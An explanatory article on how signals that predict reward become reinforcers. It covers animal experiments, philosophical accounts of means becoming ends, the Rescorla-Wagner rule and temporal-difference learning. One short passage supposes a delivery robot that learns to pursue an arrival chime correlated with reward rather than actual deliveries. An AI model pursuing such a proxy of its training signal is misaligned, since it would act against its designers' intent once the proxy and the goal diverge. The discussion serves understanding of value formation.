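# Learned reinforcers: how a signal that predicts reward can become rewarding in itself, and what this means for how values form

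## What a learned reinforcer is and how one is detected

A learned reinforcer is a signal, such as a light or a tone, that at first had little effect on an animal's behaviour, came to predict reward, and now strengthens behaviour by itself. Psychologists usually call it a "conditioned" or "secondary" reinforcer and have studied it since the 1930s, mostly in rats and pigeons. The same idea appears in theories of why people value money and praise, and in methods for training artificial agents.

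*On the origin of the reward function* (Rigoli, 2025) describes a simple version of the standard two-stage experiment. In the first stage, a hungry rat sees a light followed by food many times. In the second, the experimenter gives the rat a new lever that only turns on the light. The rat presses it repeatedly. Since the lever has never produced food, the rat seems to press it at least partly because of the light and its past pairing with food.

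A *reinforcer* is an event that makes the behaviour it follows more likely in future, whether or not the animal enjoys the event. *Reward* is the everyday word for an outcome that an animal seeks, and food counts as one even when the animal did nothing to get it. Food for a hungry rat is also a *primary reinforcer*, because it reinforces behaviour without prior learning, whereas the light does so only because of what the rat has learned.

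The two stages involve different kinds of learning. In *Pavlovian* learning, the animal learns a relation between events that occur regardless of what it does, such as a light followed by food. In *instrumental* learning, the outcome depends on what the animal does, such as pressing a lever. A learned reinforcer connects the two, because a light that has been paired with food can then reinforce pressing a lever that turns it on.

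*Extinction* is the decline of a learned response once the outcome stops coming. Fernando, Murray and Milton (2013), in *The amygdala*, stress that the animal keeps the old connection and forms a new memory that suppresses it. Extinction complicates experiments on learned reinforcers because every press in the lever stage shows the rat the light without food, which weakens the effect being measured.

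A person treats a thing as an *end* if they want it for its own sake, and as a *means* if they want it only for what it leads to. Rigoli describes this with a *reward function*, which assigns a number to each outcome that a decision-maker can foresee. In Rigoli's example, a chocolate bar gets 10 and the fridge gets zero, but people still open the fridge to get the chocolate. The rat's pressing would look the same whether the light had value of its own, like the chocolate, or none, like the fridge.

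### The new-response test

Psychologists call the lever stage a test of the acquisition of a new response. Fernando and colleagues describe its usual form, which goes as follows:

1. The experimenter presents a cue, such as a tone, and follows it with food. The rat has no lever to press during this stage, so it cannot connect pressing with food.
2. Two levers become available. A press on one produces the cue. A press on the other, the control lever, does nothing.
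3. No food comes, whatever the rat does. If the rat presses the cue lever more than the control lever, the cue has reinforced the pressing.

The control lever helps account for the possibility that the rats press out of restlessness. Hungry rats are restless in a box where they have eaten, which would raise pressing on both levers, so the experimenter compares how often the rats press each one.

The comparison is fair only if both levers are equally unfamiliar to the rat. In the main experiments of *Cues Paired with either Rapid or Slower Self-Administered Cocaine Injections*, the control lever had been in the box during earlier sessions but the cue lever was new, so the rats might have pressed the cue lever simply because it was new. The experimenters therefore added a version with thirsty rats. For ten days the rats learned that a light and tone accompanied a tenth of a millilitre of water,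 and then they encountered both levers for the first time. On average, every second press on the cue lever produced five seconds of light and tone, and the rats received no water during the 40-minute session.

The other details vary between studies. In *Environmental enrichment promotes adaptive responding during tests of behavioral regulation* (2024), the cue was an illuminated lever, and the rats responded by poking their snouts into an active or an inactive port. The experimenters removed the food cup before the test so the rats could not keep checking it for a pellet.

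Rats will work a little for a light or a sound just because it is a change in a dull box. If the control lever does nothing, this could explain why they press the other lever more. One way to rule this out is to have the control lever produce a different cue. In *Preconditioned cues have no value* (2017), one lever produced two seconds of a cue that had preceded reward, and the other produced two seconds of a cue that had gone unrewarded. The rats pressed more for the cue that had preceded reward. A general liking for change cannot explain this preference, because both levers produced a cue.

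González, Seitz and colleagues (2021), in *Elements of a Compound Elicit Little Conditioned Reinforcement*, used a separate group of animals for the same purpose, and their results show how much the details can matter. They trained 24 hungry rats for four days, pairing a ten-second combination of light and sound with a sugar pellet 32 times a day. Then they put a new lever in the box for two half-hour sessions. Some rats could press it for the whole combination, and others for only the sound from it. A control group could press for a sound that had never accompanied food.

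The rats that could switch on the whole combination pressed much more than the rest. Pressing fell between the first five minutes and the last five, but these rats still pressed more. Surprisingly, the rats that heard the trained sound alone pressed no more for it than the control rats did for theirs, even though the trained sound had been part of 128 pairings with a pellet. González and colleagues offer two explanations. The rats may have learned the combination as a single cue, which the sound alone did not closely resemble, or they may have learned mostly about the light and little about the sound. A cue that accompanied food every time can therefore still fail the test.

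The positive result also has a weakness. Only the rats with the whole combination could switch on a light by pressing, so some of their extra presses may reflect the appeal of a flashing light. A group that pressed for an equally stimulating combination that had never been paired with food would have shown whether this was the case.

### Why slower extinction proved too little

Earlier researchers tested for learned reinforcement by measuring how long an old habit lasted after the original reward stopped. In 1938 Bugelski trained rats to press a lever that delivered a food pellet together with a click, and then stopped the food. The lever still clicked for some rats but not for others. The rats that still heard the click kept pressing for longer, as expected if the click had become a reinforcer.

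González and colleagues point to another explanation, *generalization decrement*, in which a learned response weakens when the situation differs from the one in which the animal learned it. The new situation was more like training for rats that still heard the click, because only the food was missing, than for rats that had lost both. The click may therefore have kept the situation familiar without reinforcing lever pressing.

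Dulaney and Bell (2008), in *Resistance to extinction, generalization decrement, and conditioned reinforcement*, examined this with pigeons that had learned to peck a key for food. When the food stopped, the feeder and its light kept operating for some birds and stayed off for others. The birds whose empty feeder still operated kept pecking for longer. Dulaney and Bell take this as support for generalization decrement, but the result would also fit a feeder light that acts as a learned reinforcer, so the method can't distinguish the two explanations. The new-response test avoids this problem because the rat has to learn to press for the cue alone, and there is no old habit for the cue to preserve.

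Researchers also tried chains, in which one response produces a signal and a later response, made once the signal is on, produces food. Because the first response eventually leads to food, the food may sustain it without the signal adding anything. *Conditioned Reinforcement* (Bell and McDevitt, 2014) treats three explanations as alternatives or supplements to learned reinforcement. In *marking*, a striking event straight after a response makes the response easier to remember when reward arrives later. In *bridging*, the signal fills the gap between response and reward. In *timing*, the signal indicates how near the reward is. Marking and bridging both require an eventual reward, so they are unlikely to explain responding in a test where food never comes.

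### Three claims that need separate evidence

It is easy to slide from "the rat has learned about the light" to "the rat wants the light". Between them lie three claims, which call for different measurements:

- The signal predicts reward. Anticipation is the evidence here. González and colleagues, for instance, compared how often their rats visited the food cup during the cue and during the ten seconds before it.
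- The signal strengthens new behaviour. This is what the new-response test measures.
- The animal wants the signal even when it does not want the reward. To check this, an experimenter has to spoil the reward first, for example by pairing the food with illness, and then see whether the rat still works for the light.

An animal can connect a signal with reward and still not work for the signal. In *Preconditioned cues have no value*, one cue came before a second cue, before either was linked to reward. The second cue was then followed by reward. Rats trained this way usually go to the food cup when the first cue sounds, so they have somehow connected it with food. Yet in the paper's lever test, rats pressed little for the first cue, no more than for a comparison cue.

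Reinforcement may also occur without wanting. The rat could come to press more often out of habit, without aiming at the light that the press produces. Or it may aim at the light because food has always followed it, and still expect food. Rigoli gives this as the reason it is premature to conclude from the basic experiment that the light has become an end in itself.

### The idea before and after the first experiments

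Philosophers asked how means become ends long before psychologists studied the question in animals. In *Utilitarianism* (1863), John Stuart Mill held that happiness is the only thing desirable as an end, so he had to explain why people plainly desire other things. He explained it by association. Money is originally no more desirable than "any heap of glittering pebbles", and people want it for what it buys. Because money is associated with satisfying so many desires, they come to want it for itself, and their desire to possess it can grow while their desire to spend it fades. Mill explained the love of power, fame and virtue in a similar way. He welcomed the love of virtue for its own sake because he thought nothing makes a person more of a blessing to others.

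Mill tried to save his principle by calling money and virtue parts of happiness once people desire them for themselves. G. E. Moore, in the "Hedonism" chapter of *Principia Ethica* (1903), saw a "naked and glaring contradiction" in this, because if people desire money for itself, pleasure is not the only thing they desire. This is an objection to Mill's ethics, and it relies on his psychological claim that people can come to desire money for itself.

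The Russian physiologist Ivan Pavlov measured association by counting drops of saliva. A dog that had often heard a metronome before food would salivate to the metronome alone, which showed it had learned that the sound predicted food. But the dogs could not work for the sound, so the experiments could not show whether it would reinforce behavior.

The American psychologist B. F. Skinner ran an early new-response test in the 1930s. He gave four hungry rats sixty pairings of food with the sound of the food dispenser, then connected a lever to the dispenser and left the dispenser empty. The rats pressed the lever many times for the sound alone before they slowed down. The test used only one lever, so it lacked the control used in later versions. Skinner had also noticed that many rats learned to press for food after a single pellet. In *The Behavior of Organisms at Fifty*, he explained that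 he "had unwittingly conditioned the sound of the dispenser as a reinforcer". The sound came as soon as the rat pressed the lever, before it could reach the pellet.

Clark Hull, at Yale, made the idea part of a general theory of behaviour in the 1940s. In his account, a primary reinforcer works by reducing a bodily need such as hunger, and a stimulus that regularly accompanies this reduction becomes a reinforcer itself. A theory based on a few bodily needs might then explain motives far removed from them, such as the love of money.

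In *The Functional Autonomy of Motives*, Gordon Allport (1937) argued that adult motives grow out of earlier ones and then stop depending on them, so that the remaining bond is "historical, not functional". One of his examples is a former sailor, now a wealthy banker, who still craves the sea that was once only his way of earning a living. Another is a workman who cannot do a slipshod job even when careful work costs him money. Allport contrasted such motives, which persist and in some cases get stronger, with the simple conditioned reflex, which dies out unless the original stimulus returns from time to time.

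Much of Allport's evidence about people is anecdotal, and the anecdotes don't rule out new rewards. The banker may like the quiet of the sea, and the workman may take pleasure in a clean joint. But his contrast does raise a problem for explaining human values through conditioning, because a signal that loses its power soon after the food stops seems a poor model for a lifelong attachment.

### Artificial agents, and what hangs on the question

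In reinforcement learning, an artificial agent is a program that observes its situation, acts, and receives a number that scores the result, called the *reward signal*. The part of the agent that chooses actions is its *policy*. Training adjusts the policy so that actions that led to more reward become more likely, which is reinforcement in the psychologists' sense. Many agents also learn a *value function*, which estimates the reward still to come. These definitions don't determine what the trained policy will pursue.

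For people, the question bears on how far values can change. Someone who values money only as a means should lose interest once it buys nothing, but someone who has come to value it for itself may go on hoarding it, and explaining what money is for will not weaken the desire. The same applies to approval, or to a professional standard that once brought promotion.

For AI systems, the question is what happens when training ends. Suppose a delivery robot earns reward whenever a parcel reaches the right door, and a chime always sounds on arrival. The chime is a correlate of reward, meaning it accompanies reward throughout training, though the designer never meant the robot to pursue it. A robot that pursues deliveries and one that pursues chimes may behave identically during training, but they will behave differently if a chime later sounds at the wrong door.

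## How a neutral signal acquires reinforcing power

A cue usually becomes a learned reinforcer by being paired with food, but pairing does not always work. In the experiment by González and colleagues, a sound that had always accompanied food failed the lever test. Whether a cue becomes a reinforcer also depends on its timing, whether food arrives without it, and how much the animal already expects the food.

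### Timing and contingency

Researchers have mostly studied these conditions by measuring anticipation rather than by using lever tests. The results below are therefore relevant to learned reinforcement only if a cue must predict reward before it can reinforce behavior.

A cue generally works better the sooner food follows it. The time between one pairing and the next also matters. Harris and Gallistel, in *Information, certainty, and learning*, combine these two intervals in a single number, the cue's *informativeness*. When food comes only after the cue, this is the average time between food deliveries divided by the average time from cue to food. If food comes every 100 seconds and a light comes on 10 seconds before it, the light's informativeness is 10.

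Harris and Gallistel trained 14 groups of rats with ratios from 1.5 to 300. In one group the light came on about 12 seconds before the food, which arrived every 72 seconds on average, for a ratio of 6. In another the light came on about 14 seconds before the food, which arrived only every 70 minutes, for a ratio of 300. Across the groups, rats with higher ratios started responding to the light after fewer pairings. Doubling the ratio cut the number of pairings they needed by a little over a third. In earlier experiments with pigeons, doubling the ratio cut the number by about half.

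A simple count of pairings is a poor guide to learning. Harris and Gallistel cite a 2024 experiment in which Burke and colleagues removed nine out of every ten pairings from a training schedule. Animals on the reduced schedule needed only a tenth as many pairings to learn.

Food that arrives without the cue also weakens learning. In the 1960s the psychologist Robert Rescorla kept the pairings of a cue and an outcome the same but added outcomes while the cue was off. When the outcome occurred as often without the cue as with it, the animals did not learn to respond to the cue. Psychologists say the outcome was no longer *contingent* on the cue.

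In *Bridging Computation and Representation in Associative Learning*, Gershman (2025) contrasts two explanations of such results. On the classical view, an association forms when two events occur close together in time. On the other, the animal learns how often food comes during the cue and how often it comes in general, and responds according to the difference. The best-known classical model can explain more than its simplicity suggests, because learning in it depends on surprise.

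### The Rescorla-Wagner rule

Rescorla and Allan Wagner published the model in 1972. For a single cue, the rule is:

V(t+1) = V(t) + a(R − V(t))

V(t) is the value of the cue on trial t, and R is the size of the reward that follows. The *prediction error*, R − V(t), is how much better or worse the outcome was than the animal expected. The learning rate, a, is the fraction of the error, between 0 and 1, that the animal corrects on each trial.

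Suppose a light starts with no value, a pellet is worth 10, and the learning rate is 0.2. The first four pairings go as follows:

| Pairing | Value before | Prediction error | Change | Value after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 10 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 8 | 1.6 | 3.6 |
| 3 | 3.6 | 6.4 | 1.28 | 4.88 |
| 4 | 4.88 | 5.12 | 1.02 | 5.90 |

The light gains less each time because the pellet surprises the rat less. After 20 pairings its value is about 9.9, and further pairings add almost nothing. If the food then stops, R is zero, the error turns negative and the value falls. (Here the rule is too simple, since animals keep the old connection after extinction.)

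When several cues appear together, the animal's expectation is the sum of their values, and each cue present changes by the same rule:

change in V = a(R − sum of the values of all cues present)

This explains *blocking*, which Leon Kamin reported in the 1960s. Suppose the light has already reached a value of 10, and the experimenter now presents a tone with it before the usual pellet. The rat expects 10 and gets 10, so the error is zero and the tone gains no value, however many pairings follow. Animals trained this way do respond less to the added cue than animals given the same number of pairings with that cue alone.

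The rule can also account for Rescorla's result with extra outcomes if the experimental box counts as a cue. Food that arrives while the light is off makes the box a predictor of food, so the light can gain less associative strength.

*Learning to predict*, a chapter from Samuel Gershman's textbook on computational neuroscience, describes how cues can lose value even when food always follows them. If a rat learns about a light and a tone separately until each has a value of 10, then gets a single pellet when they appear together, it expects 20 and gets 10. With a learning rate of 0.2, each cue's value drops from 10 to 8. Rescorla found such a drop in 1970.

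A 1962 experiment by Egger and Miller suggests that something like blocking also affects learned reinforcement. As González and colleagues describe it, a tone came on, a light joined it, and both ended when food arrived. Later, the tone alone reinforced lever pressing but the light alone did not. Egger and Miller concluded that a cue must provide new information about food to become a reinforcer, and the light provided none because the tone already predicted the food. González and colleagues point out that the result may instead reflect how closely each test resembled training, since the rats had heard the tone alone at the start of every trial but had never seen the light alone.

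In González and colleagues' own experiment, the sound and the light started and ended together, so neither signaled the other. If both were equally noticeable, the Rescorla-Wagner rule would give each half of the value, and the rats should have pressed at least somewhat more for the sound than the control rats did. González and colleagues also consider a version in which the combination counts as a third cue, which leaves the sound with a third of the value. This version comes closer to their result but still predicts some extra pressing. The light may have been so noticeable that it gained nearly all the value, an effect known as *overshadowing*. The experiment was also small, so it could have missed a modest effect.

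The rule doesn't explain some kinds of learning. If a rat hears a tone many times with no food, it later takes longer to learn that the tone predicts food. According to the rule, the early presentations should make no difference, because the rat neither expected food nor received it. Animals can also learn about a cue while it is absent. If a light and a tone together precede food, and later the light alone does, the animal responds less to the tone. The rule can't explain this decline because it changes the predictive strength only of cues that are present.

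Rigoli notes that researchers have rarely tested models of this kind on learned reinforcers with lever tests. González and colleagues list it as an open question whether a cue's V is proportional to its power to reinforce a new response.

### Second-order conditioning and the order of training

In *second-order conditioning*, the experimenter first pairs a cue with food, then pairs a new cue with the first one and gives no food. Animals learn to respond to the new cue too. The Rescorla-Wagner rule cannot produce this, because the reward R is zero whenever the new cue appears. Temporal-difference learning explains it, because a rise in expected reward drives learning much as reward itself does.

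The effect is limited because the animal can also learn that food never follows the new cue. According to *Learning to predict*, after many pairings without food, the new cue starts to signal that food will not come.

In *sensory preconditioning*, the experimenter first pairs two cues with each other, then pairs one of them with food. Melissa Sharpe, Hannah Batchelor and Geoffrey Schoenbaum used this procedure in *Preconditioned cues have no value* to test whether a cue can become a learned reinforcer merely because the animal can infer that it leads to food.

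They used 37 rats and four sounds. For some of the rats, a clicker came before a tone, and white noise came before a siren. (For others the sounds swapped roles.) Each sound lasted ten seconds. In the first experiment, with 22 rats, the training had two stages:

1. The rats heard the clicker followed by the tone 12 times, and the noise followed by the siren 12 times, without food.
2. Over four days, they heard the tone 48 times, each time followed by two sugar pellets, and the siren 48 times with nothing after it.

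The other 15 rats went through the two stages in reverse order, so the tone already predicted food when they first heard the clicker before it.

The rats then had two half-hour lever tests, the first with the clicker and the noise, the second with the tone and the siren. Finally, the experimenters took out the levers, put back the food cup and measured how long the rats kept their heads in it during each sound.

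| Measure | Clicker and tone together before food training | Clicker and tone together after food training |
|---|---|---|
| Pressing for the clicker | No more than for the noise | More than for the noise |
| Pressing for the tone | More than for the siren | More than for the siren |
| Time in the food cup during the clicker | More than during the noise | More than during the noise |

In the first experiment, knowing a route to reward was enough to guide the rats' search for food but not to make the first step on the route reinforcing.

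Sharpe and colleagues attribute the difference to the tone's value when the rats heard the two sounds together. In the second experiment, the tone was already valuable, and the clicker could take on some of that value. In the first, the tone had no value yet, and the clicker did not gain any when the rats later learned that the tone led to food. They call the value that a cue acquires directly *cached*, meaning that the animal stores it with the cue and can use it without recalling the outcome.

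Other researchers had suggested that a preconditioned cue might acquire value after all, because the tone might remind the rat of the clicker during food training and let the clicker become associated with the food directly. *How common is a common error term?* describes this possibility and one other, in which the clicker reminds the rat of the tone during the test, and the tone then reminds it of food. The lever result doesn't rule out reminding, but it suggests that reminding did not give the clicker value of its own.

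Extinction experiments suggest the same conclusion. *Understanding Associative Learning Through Higher-Order Conditioning* reviews studies in which extinguishing the response to the tone after training weakened responding to a preconditioned cue but not to a second-order cue. A preconditioned cue seems to depend on the tone still predicting food, whereas a second-order cue can keep its effect after the tone stops predicting it. The review adds that details of the procedure, such as whether the two cues overlap, can change what animals learn in second-order conditioning. *Responding to preconditioned cues is devaluation sensitive and requires orbitofrontal cortex* reports that responding to a preconditioned cue also depends on the current value of the food.

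The lever result has some weak points. The clicker test always came before the tone test, when the levers were least familiar, although this was also true in the second experiment, where the rats did press for the clicker. More seriously, the evidence that they pressed for it comes from only 15 rats and an analysis that pools the clicker and the tone. Sharpe and colleagues found no sign that the clicker worked less well than the tone, and inferred from this that it worked. Their conclusion also fits poorly with other studies they cite, in which animals did work for a cue because of the particular food it brought to mind. The safest reading is that knowing a sequence of events leads to reward does not automatically make the first event reinforcing.

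### Chained schedules

In second-order conditioning, the cues come whatever the animal does. In a chain of responses, or *chained schedule*, the animal has to earn them.

González and colleagues describe a 1969 experiment by Zimmerman in which rats could turn on a light by pressing a lever, but only after a fixed time had passed. A second lever then delivered food. Animals that work for food on a fixed timetable tend to press slowly at first and speed up as the time approaches. When Zimmerman made the timing of the light irregular, his rats changed to a steady pace, as they would have for food. The light seemed to control their pressing much as food does. But the food at the end may have sustained the pressing, as in any chain of responses that leads to food.

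Signals of this kind can keep an animal working through long gaps between rewards. In *Nicotine enhances the ability of cues to control behavior*, mice had to respond 11 times on average to produce a one-second sound-and-light cue, and only every fourth cue brought sugar, so they made about 44 responses for each delivery of sugar.

To compare two signals, experimenters run two chains side by side. A pigeon can peck either of two keys, and pecking a key sometimes turns on that key's signal. Food follows after a delay that depends on the signal. Experimenters measure how much each signal is worth by the share of pecks its key gets before either signal comes on.

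### What sets a signal's strength

An option does not necessarily become more attractive when it produces more signals that have accompanied food. In *The effect of conditioned reinforcement rate on choice*, Fantino and Romanowich (2007) reviewed experiments in which one option provided extra signals during the wait for food. Animals responded faster during that wait but chose the option no more often, and if anything less often. The reviewers' explanation is that the extra signals did not mean food was any closer.

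That explanation comes from *delay-reduction theory*, which Edmund Fantino had proposed in 1969. A signal is a strong reinforcer, on this theory, if its arrival means that food is much closer than it was before. For two chains with equally long choice periods, the theory predicts:

share of choices for signal 1 = (T − t₁) / ((T − t₁) + (T − t₂))

T is the average time to food from the start of the choice period, and t₁ and t₂ are the average times to food from the moment each of the two signals comes on.

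Suppose the choice period lasts 30 seconds on average, and two equally frequent signals come 10 and 30 seconds before food. The average wait after a signal is 20 seconds, so T is 50 seconds. The first signal reduces the wait by 40 seconds and the second by 20, so the animal should choose the first two-thirds of the time. If the choice period lasts 300 seconds instead and the signals stay the same, T is 320 seconds and the reductions are 310 and 290. The animal should then be almost indifferent, choosing the first signal about 52% of the time.

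In James Mazur's *hyperbolic-decay model*, a signal's value falls steeply over the first few seconds of delay to food and more slowly after that. Mazur argues in *Choice, delay, probability, and conditioned reinforcement* that the model predicts the strength of learned reinforcers rather than that of the delayed food. Experiments on choice, mostly with pigeons, support this focus on delay. *Delay of Reinforcement Versus Rate of Reinforcement in Pavlovian Conditioning* cites several reports that animals prefer a response that leads to food quickly but rarely over one that leads to food slowly but often.

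Signals may also reinforce because they carry information about reward, an idea that Shahan and Cunningham (2015) revisit in *Conditioned reinforcement and information theory reconsidered*. One measure of this is informativeness, the ratio of the usual wait for reward to the wait after the signal. In the first example above, this ratio is 5 for the 10-second signal but only 1.7 for the 30-second signal. The 10-second signal therefore ranks higher on both informativeness and delay reduction, and the two measures agree in many experiments.

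The two accounts make different predictions about a signal that no food is coming. This signal gives the animal as much information as a signal that food is certain, but it does not mean that food is any closer. If information is itself rewarding, animals should work for either signal, but if only the food signal is a learned reinforcer, the no-food signal should have zero or negative value.

### Observing responses and paradoxical choice

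In 1951 L. B. Wyckoff gave pigeons a white key that alternated unpredictably between two states. Pecking it brought food every 30 seconds in the first state and nothing in the second. Stepping on a pedal turned the key red in the first state and green in the second, which showed the pigeon which state the key was in but did not affect the food. The pigeons readily learned to step on the pedal, which psychologists call an *observing response*.

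The pedal produced both good and bad news. Later experimenters removed one of the signals to separate their effects, and found that bad news alone did not keep pigeons observing. Roper and Zentall found that the preference for signals was not strongest when there was a 50% chance of food, although this is when a signal removes the most uncertainty. Many researchers therefore dropped the idea that information itself is rewarding.

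It came back partly because of *paradoxical choice*, in which animals give up food for signals they cannot use. The animal chooses between two options, waits a fixed time, and then either gets food or does not. After one choice, a signal immediately shows whether food is coming. After the other, the signals do not show this. Since the animal has already chosen, it cannot use the information to get more food. Yet in one experiment starlings preferred an informative option that gave food 5% of the time to an uninformative one that gave food 50% of the time. Rats give up less, though in some studies they gave up at least 20% of their potential food.

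Smith, Bailey and colleagues (2016), in *Suboptimal Choice in Pigeons*, explain such choices by the value of the good-news signal, using an equation from Mazur:

V = sum of Pᵢ / (1 + K·Dᵢ)

Dᵢ is a possible delay to food, Pᵢ is its probability, and K sets how fast value falls with delay. Only time spent in the presence of a learned reinforcer counts towards the delay. If food always follows the good-news signal after 10 seconds and K is 1, the signal's value is 1/11, or about 0.091, no matter how rarely it appears. With an uninformative signal that precedes food half the time, the animal may spend 10, 20, 30 or more seconds with the signal before it gets food. Weighting the value at each delay by its probability gives about 0.064. The informative option has the higher value because time spent with bad news is not included in its delay.

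This explains how an animal can prefer less food without valuing information. However, the equation assumes, without explaining why, that bad news does little to discourage the choice. The size of the effect may also depend partly on the procedure. *Effects of methamphetamine on signalled probability in rats using concurrent chains* describes an experiment by McDevitt and colleagues in which animals that had to try each option by itself in some trials came to choose the poorer one, while animals that always had both options available had preferences ranging from one extreme to the other.

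In *Paradoxical choice and the reinforcing value of information* (2022), Ajuwon, Ojeda and colleagues tested the two explanations with 24 rats. The rats chose between two options that each gave food half the time, ten seconds after the choice. For eight rats, the informative option produced one sound when food was coming and another when it was not. For another eight, it produced a sound only when food was coming, and for the last eight, only when it was not. After two weeks, the rats with both sounds chose the informative option 99.8% of the time, those with only the food sound 98.8%, and those with only the no-food sound 90%.

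The last figure may reflect a learned good-news signal rather than a reward from information itself. Although the only sound these rats could get from the informative option announced no food, silence after choosing it meant that food was certain. Ajuwon and colleagues accept that pressing the lever and then hearing nothing could have become a good-news signal. The rats put their heads in the food cup more during this silence than during the bad-news sound, so they had learned what it meant. They were also slower to develop the preference than the other two groups, as one would expect if animals learn less easily from the absence of a sound than from a sound. If information alone mattered, the two sounds should have worked equally well.

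Cues in gambling-like tasks also have more influence when they signal wins. *Audiovisual cues must be predictable and win-paired to drive risky choice* reports that sounds and lights made rats choose riskier options only when the cues were predictable and accompanied wins.

Goldfish can learn from learned reinforcers, so they should show paradoxical choice if that ability is enough to produce it. In *Do goldfish like to be informed?*, Ajuwon, Monteiro and colleagues (2025) gave eight goldfish more than 500 choices each between an informative option and an uninformative one that gave just as much food. The fish learned the signals, since they stayed near the feeder when food was coming and swam away when it was not, but they developed no preference for the informative option. Ajuwon and colleagues take this as a sign that birds and mammals may have evolved a separate drive to seek information.

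The fish's other choices weaken that conclusion. When they chose directly between signals, they picked the certain-food signal over signals that meant a 50% chance of food only 46% of the time, so they showed no preference for it. But they picked the no-food signal only 17% of the time. If the fish valued the certain-food signal no more than the 50% signals, and the no-food signal much less, then the learned-reinforcer account does not predict a preference for the informative option either.

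The good-news account explains more of the evidence, including the slower learning from bad news in rats and the failure of bad news alone to reinforce behavior in pigeons. It explains the 90% figure less easily, because it has to treat silence as a signal, and the rat experiment leaves open the possibility that information also has some value of its own.

### Signals of harm and safety

Signals can also take on value from unpleasant events. Rigoli cites evidence that rats avoid pressing a lever that turns on a cue for electric shock, which makes the cue a learned punisher. A signal that shock will not come can have the opposite effect, and animals prefer options that produce such *safety signals*. The Rescorla-Wagner rule shows how this could happen. Suppose shock has a value of −10 and a rat has learned that a tone fully predicts it. If a light then accompanies the tone and no shock follows,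 the rat gets 0 when it expected −10. The error is +10, so with a learning rate of 0.2 the light gains a value of 2, although nothing pleasant has ever followed it. By the same reasoning, a signal that expected food will not come should become unpleasant. Research on this case is thinner, but in one study pigeons preferred a food signal by itself to the same signal accompanied by a signal for no food. Researchers have yet to establish whether animals want safety signals for their own sake or only because no shock follows them.

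## How temporal-difference learning lets a prediction act as a reward

The Rescorla-Wagner rule fails to explain second-order conditioning, and it ignores the order of events within a trial because it treats each trial as a single event. *Temporal-difference learning*, which Richard Sutton developed for artificial agents in the 1980s, solves both problems. In an agent that learns this way, a cue can strengthen an action before any reward arrives.

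### Values and errors from one moment to the next

A reinforcement-learning agent passes through a series of situations, called *states*, and receives a reward after each step, though the reward is often zero. The *value* of a state is the total reward the agent can expect from then on if it keeps acting as it does now. Later rewards usually count for less:

value of a state = average of (r₁ + g·r₂ + g²·r₃ + …)

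Here r₁ is the reward on the next step, r₂ the reward on the step after that, and so on. The *discount factor*, g, lies between 0 and 1. If g is 0.9, a pellet worth 1 that arrives on the third step adds 0.81 to the value. If g is 1, delay makes no difference. The *value function*, V, is the agent's learned estimate of these values.

All the terms after r₁ add up to g times the value of the next state. So if the estimates are right, V(s) equals r + gV(s′) on average, where s is the current state, s′ is the next one and r is the reward received on the way. The *temporal-difference error* measures how far a single step departs from this:

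d = r + gV(s′) − V(s)

The agent then changes V(s) by a·d, where a is the learning rate. If g is zero, d is the Rescorla-Wagner prediction error for a single cue. The new term, gV(s′), lets the agent learn from a change in its own expectations.

In *Reinforcement Learning*, the field's standard textbook, Sutton and Barto (2018) describe a commuter who expects a 30-minute drive home. After 25 minutes she is stuck in a traffic jam and expects to need another 25. She can raise her original estimate towards 50 minutes right away, without waiting until she gets home. Sutton and Barto call this *bootstrapping*, which means using a later guess to correct an earlier one.

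Bootstrapping can give a state a high value even if reward has never followed it. In another of their examples, an observer watches eight short episodes. One starts in state A, moves to state B and ends without reward. The other seven start in B, and six of them end with a reward of 1. If the observer used only the reward that followed A, they would value A at zero. Temporal-difference learning, applied repeatedly to the same eight episodes, values A at three-quarters, because A led to B and reward followed B in six of the eight episodes. A is like the new cue in second-order conditioning, which gains value by being paired with a cue that already predicts reward.

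### The actor and the critic

A system that estimates value still needs a way to choose actions. In *Neuronlike adaptive elements that can solve difficult learning control problems*, Barto, Sutton and Anderson (1983) used two simple neuron-like units to balance a pole hinged to a moving cart. This design became known as *actor-critic*. The actor chooses actions, here pushes on the cart, and the critic learns the value function.

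Pole-balancing is hard to learn from reward alone. In one common version, the agent receives a penalty of 1 when the pole falls and nothing at any other time, so the mistake that caused the fall may have come many pushes earlier. The critic scores each push as it happens. If a push tips the pole into a state from which it usually falls, the value drops and d is negative, even though the pole is still up. A negative d makes the actor less likely to repeat that push in that state, and a positive d makes it more likely. The critic also uses d to correct its own estimate.

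Barto (1995), in *Adaptive Critics and the Basal Ganglia*, divides this training signal into two parts:

d = r + [gV(s′) − V(s)]

The reward, r, is primary reinforcement, and the part in brackets is secondary reinforcement. Whenever r is zero, which in many tasks is most of the time, the actor learns entirely from the part in brackets. Sutton and Barto call it "conditioned reinforcement", the psychologists' term for what a learned reinforcer provides. (Neuroscientists have found that bursts of dopamine in the brain resemble d.)

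The actor learns from changes in value. An agent that arrives in a promising state gets a positive signal, but if it stays there without reward, the signal is zero or slightly negative. Similarly, in delay-reduction theory, a stimulus reinforces only if it means that food is closer than before. The actor needs only the signal that comes straight after each action. Barto points out that the actor can still learn to pursue long-term reward, because that signal already includes the critic's long-term prediction.

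Clark Hull proposed something similar for animals in the 1940s. He thought that an action leaves a trace in the nervous system that fades within 30 to 40 seconds, too soon to explain learning over longer delays. To explain that learning, he suggested that learned reinforcement passes backwards from the goal through the events that regularly precede it.

### A light, a tone and a new lever

Suppose a light comes on, then a tone sounds, then food worth 1 arrives. The learning rate is 0.5, there is no discounting (g is 1), and both cues start with a value of zero. On each trial, the critic updates the light's value when the tone arrives and the tone's value when the food arrives.

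On the first trial, the tone's arrival changes nothing, because neither cue has any value yet. The food then produces an error of 1, and the tone's value rises to 0.5. On the second trial, the tone already has a value of 0.5 when it arrives, so the error for the light is 0 + 0.5 − 0 = 0.5, and the light's value rises to 0.25.

| Trial | Error when the tone arrives | Light's value afterwards | Error when the food arrives | Tone's value afterwards |
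|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.875 |

With more trials, both values approach 1. The light then predicts the tone and the tone predicts the food, so the tone and the food produce almost no error. Only the light still produces an error when it arrives, as long as nothing predicts it. So after long training, the light should reinforce a new response, but the tone should not reinforce a response that the rat makes while the light is on.

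After three trials, the training stops and the rat gets a new lever that only turns on the light. If the situation before each press has a value of zero, the light coming on at the first press produces an error of 0 + 0.5 − 0 = 0.5. This strengthens pressing, although the lever has never produced food. The light then goes off without a tone or food, which gives an error of 0 + 0 − 0.5 = −0.5, and the critic halves the light's value to 0.25. The error when the light comes on is therefore 0.25 at the second press, 0.125 at the third, and so on.

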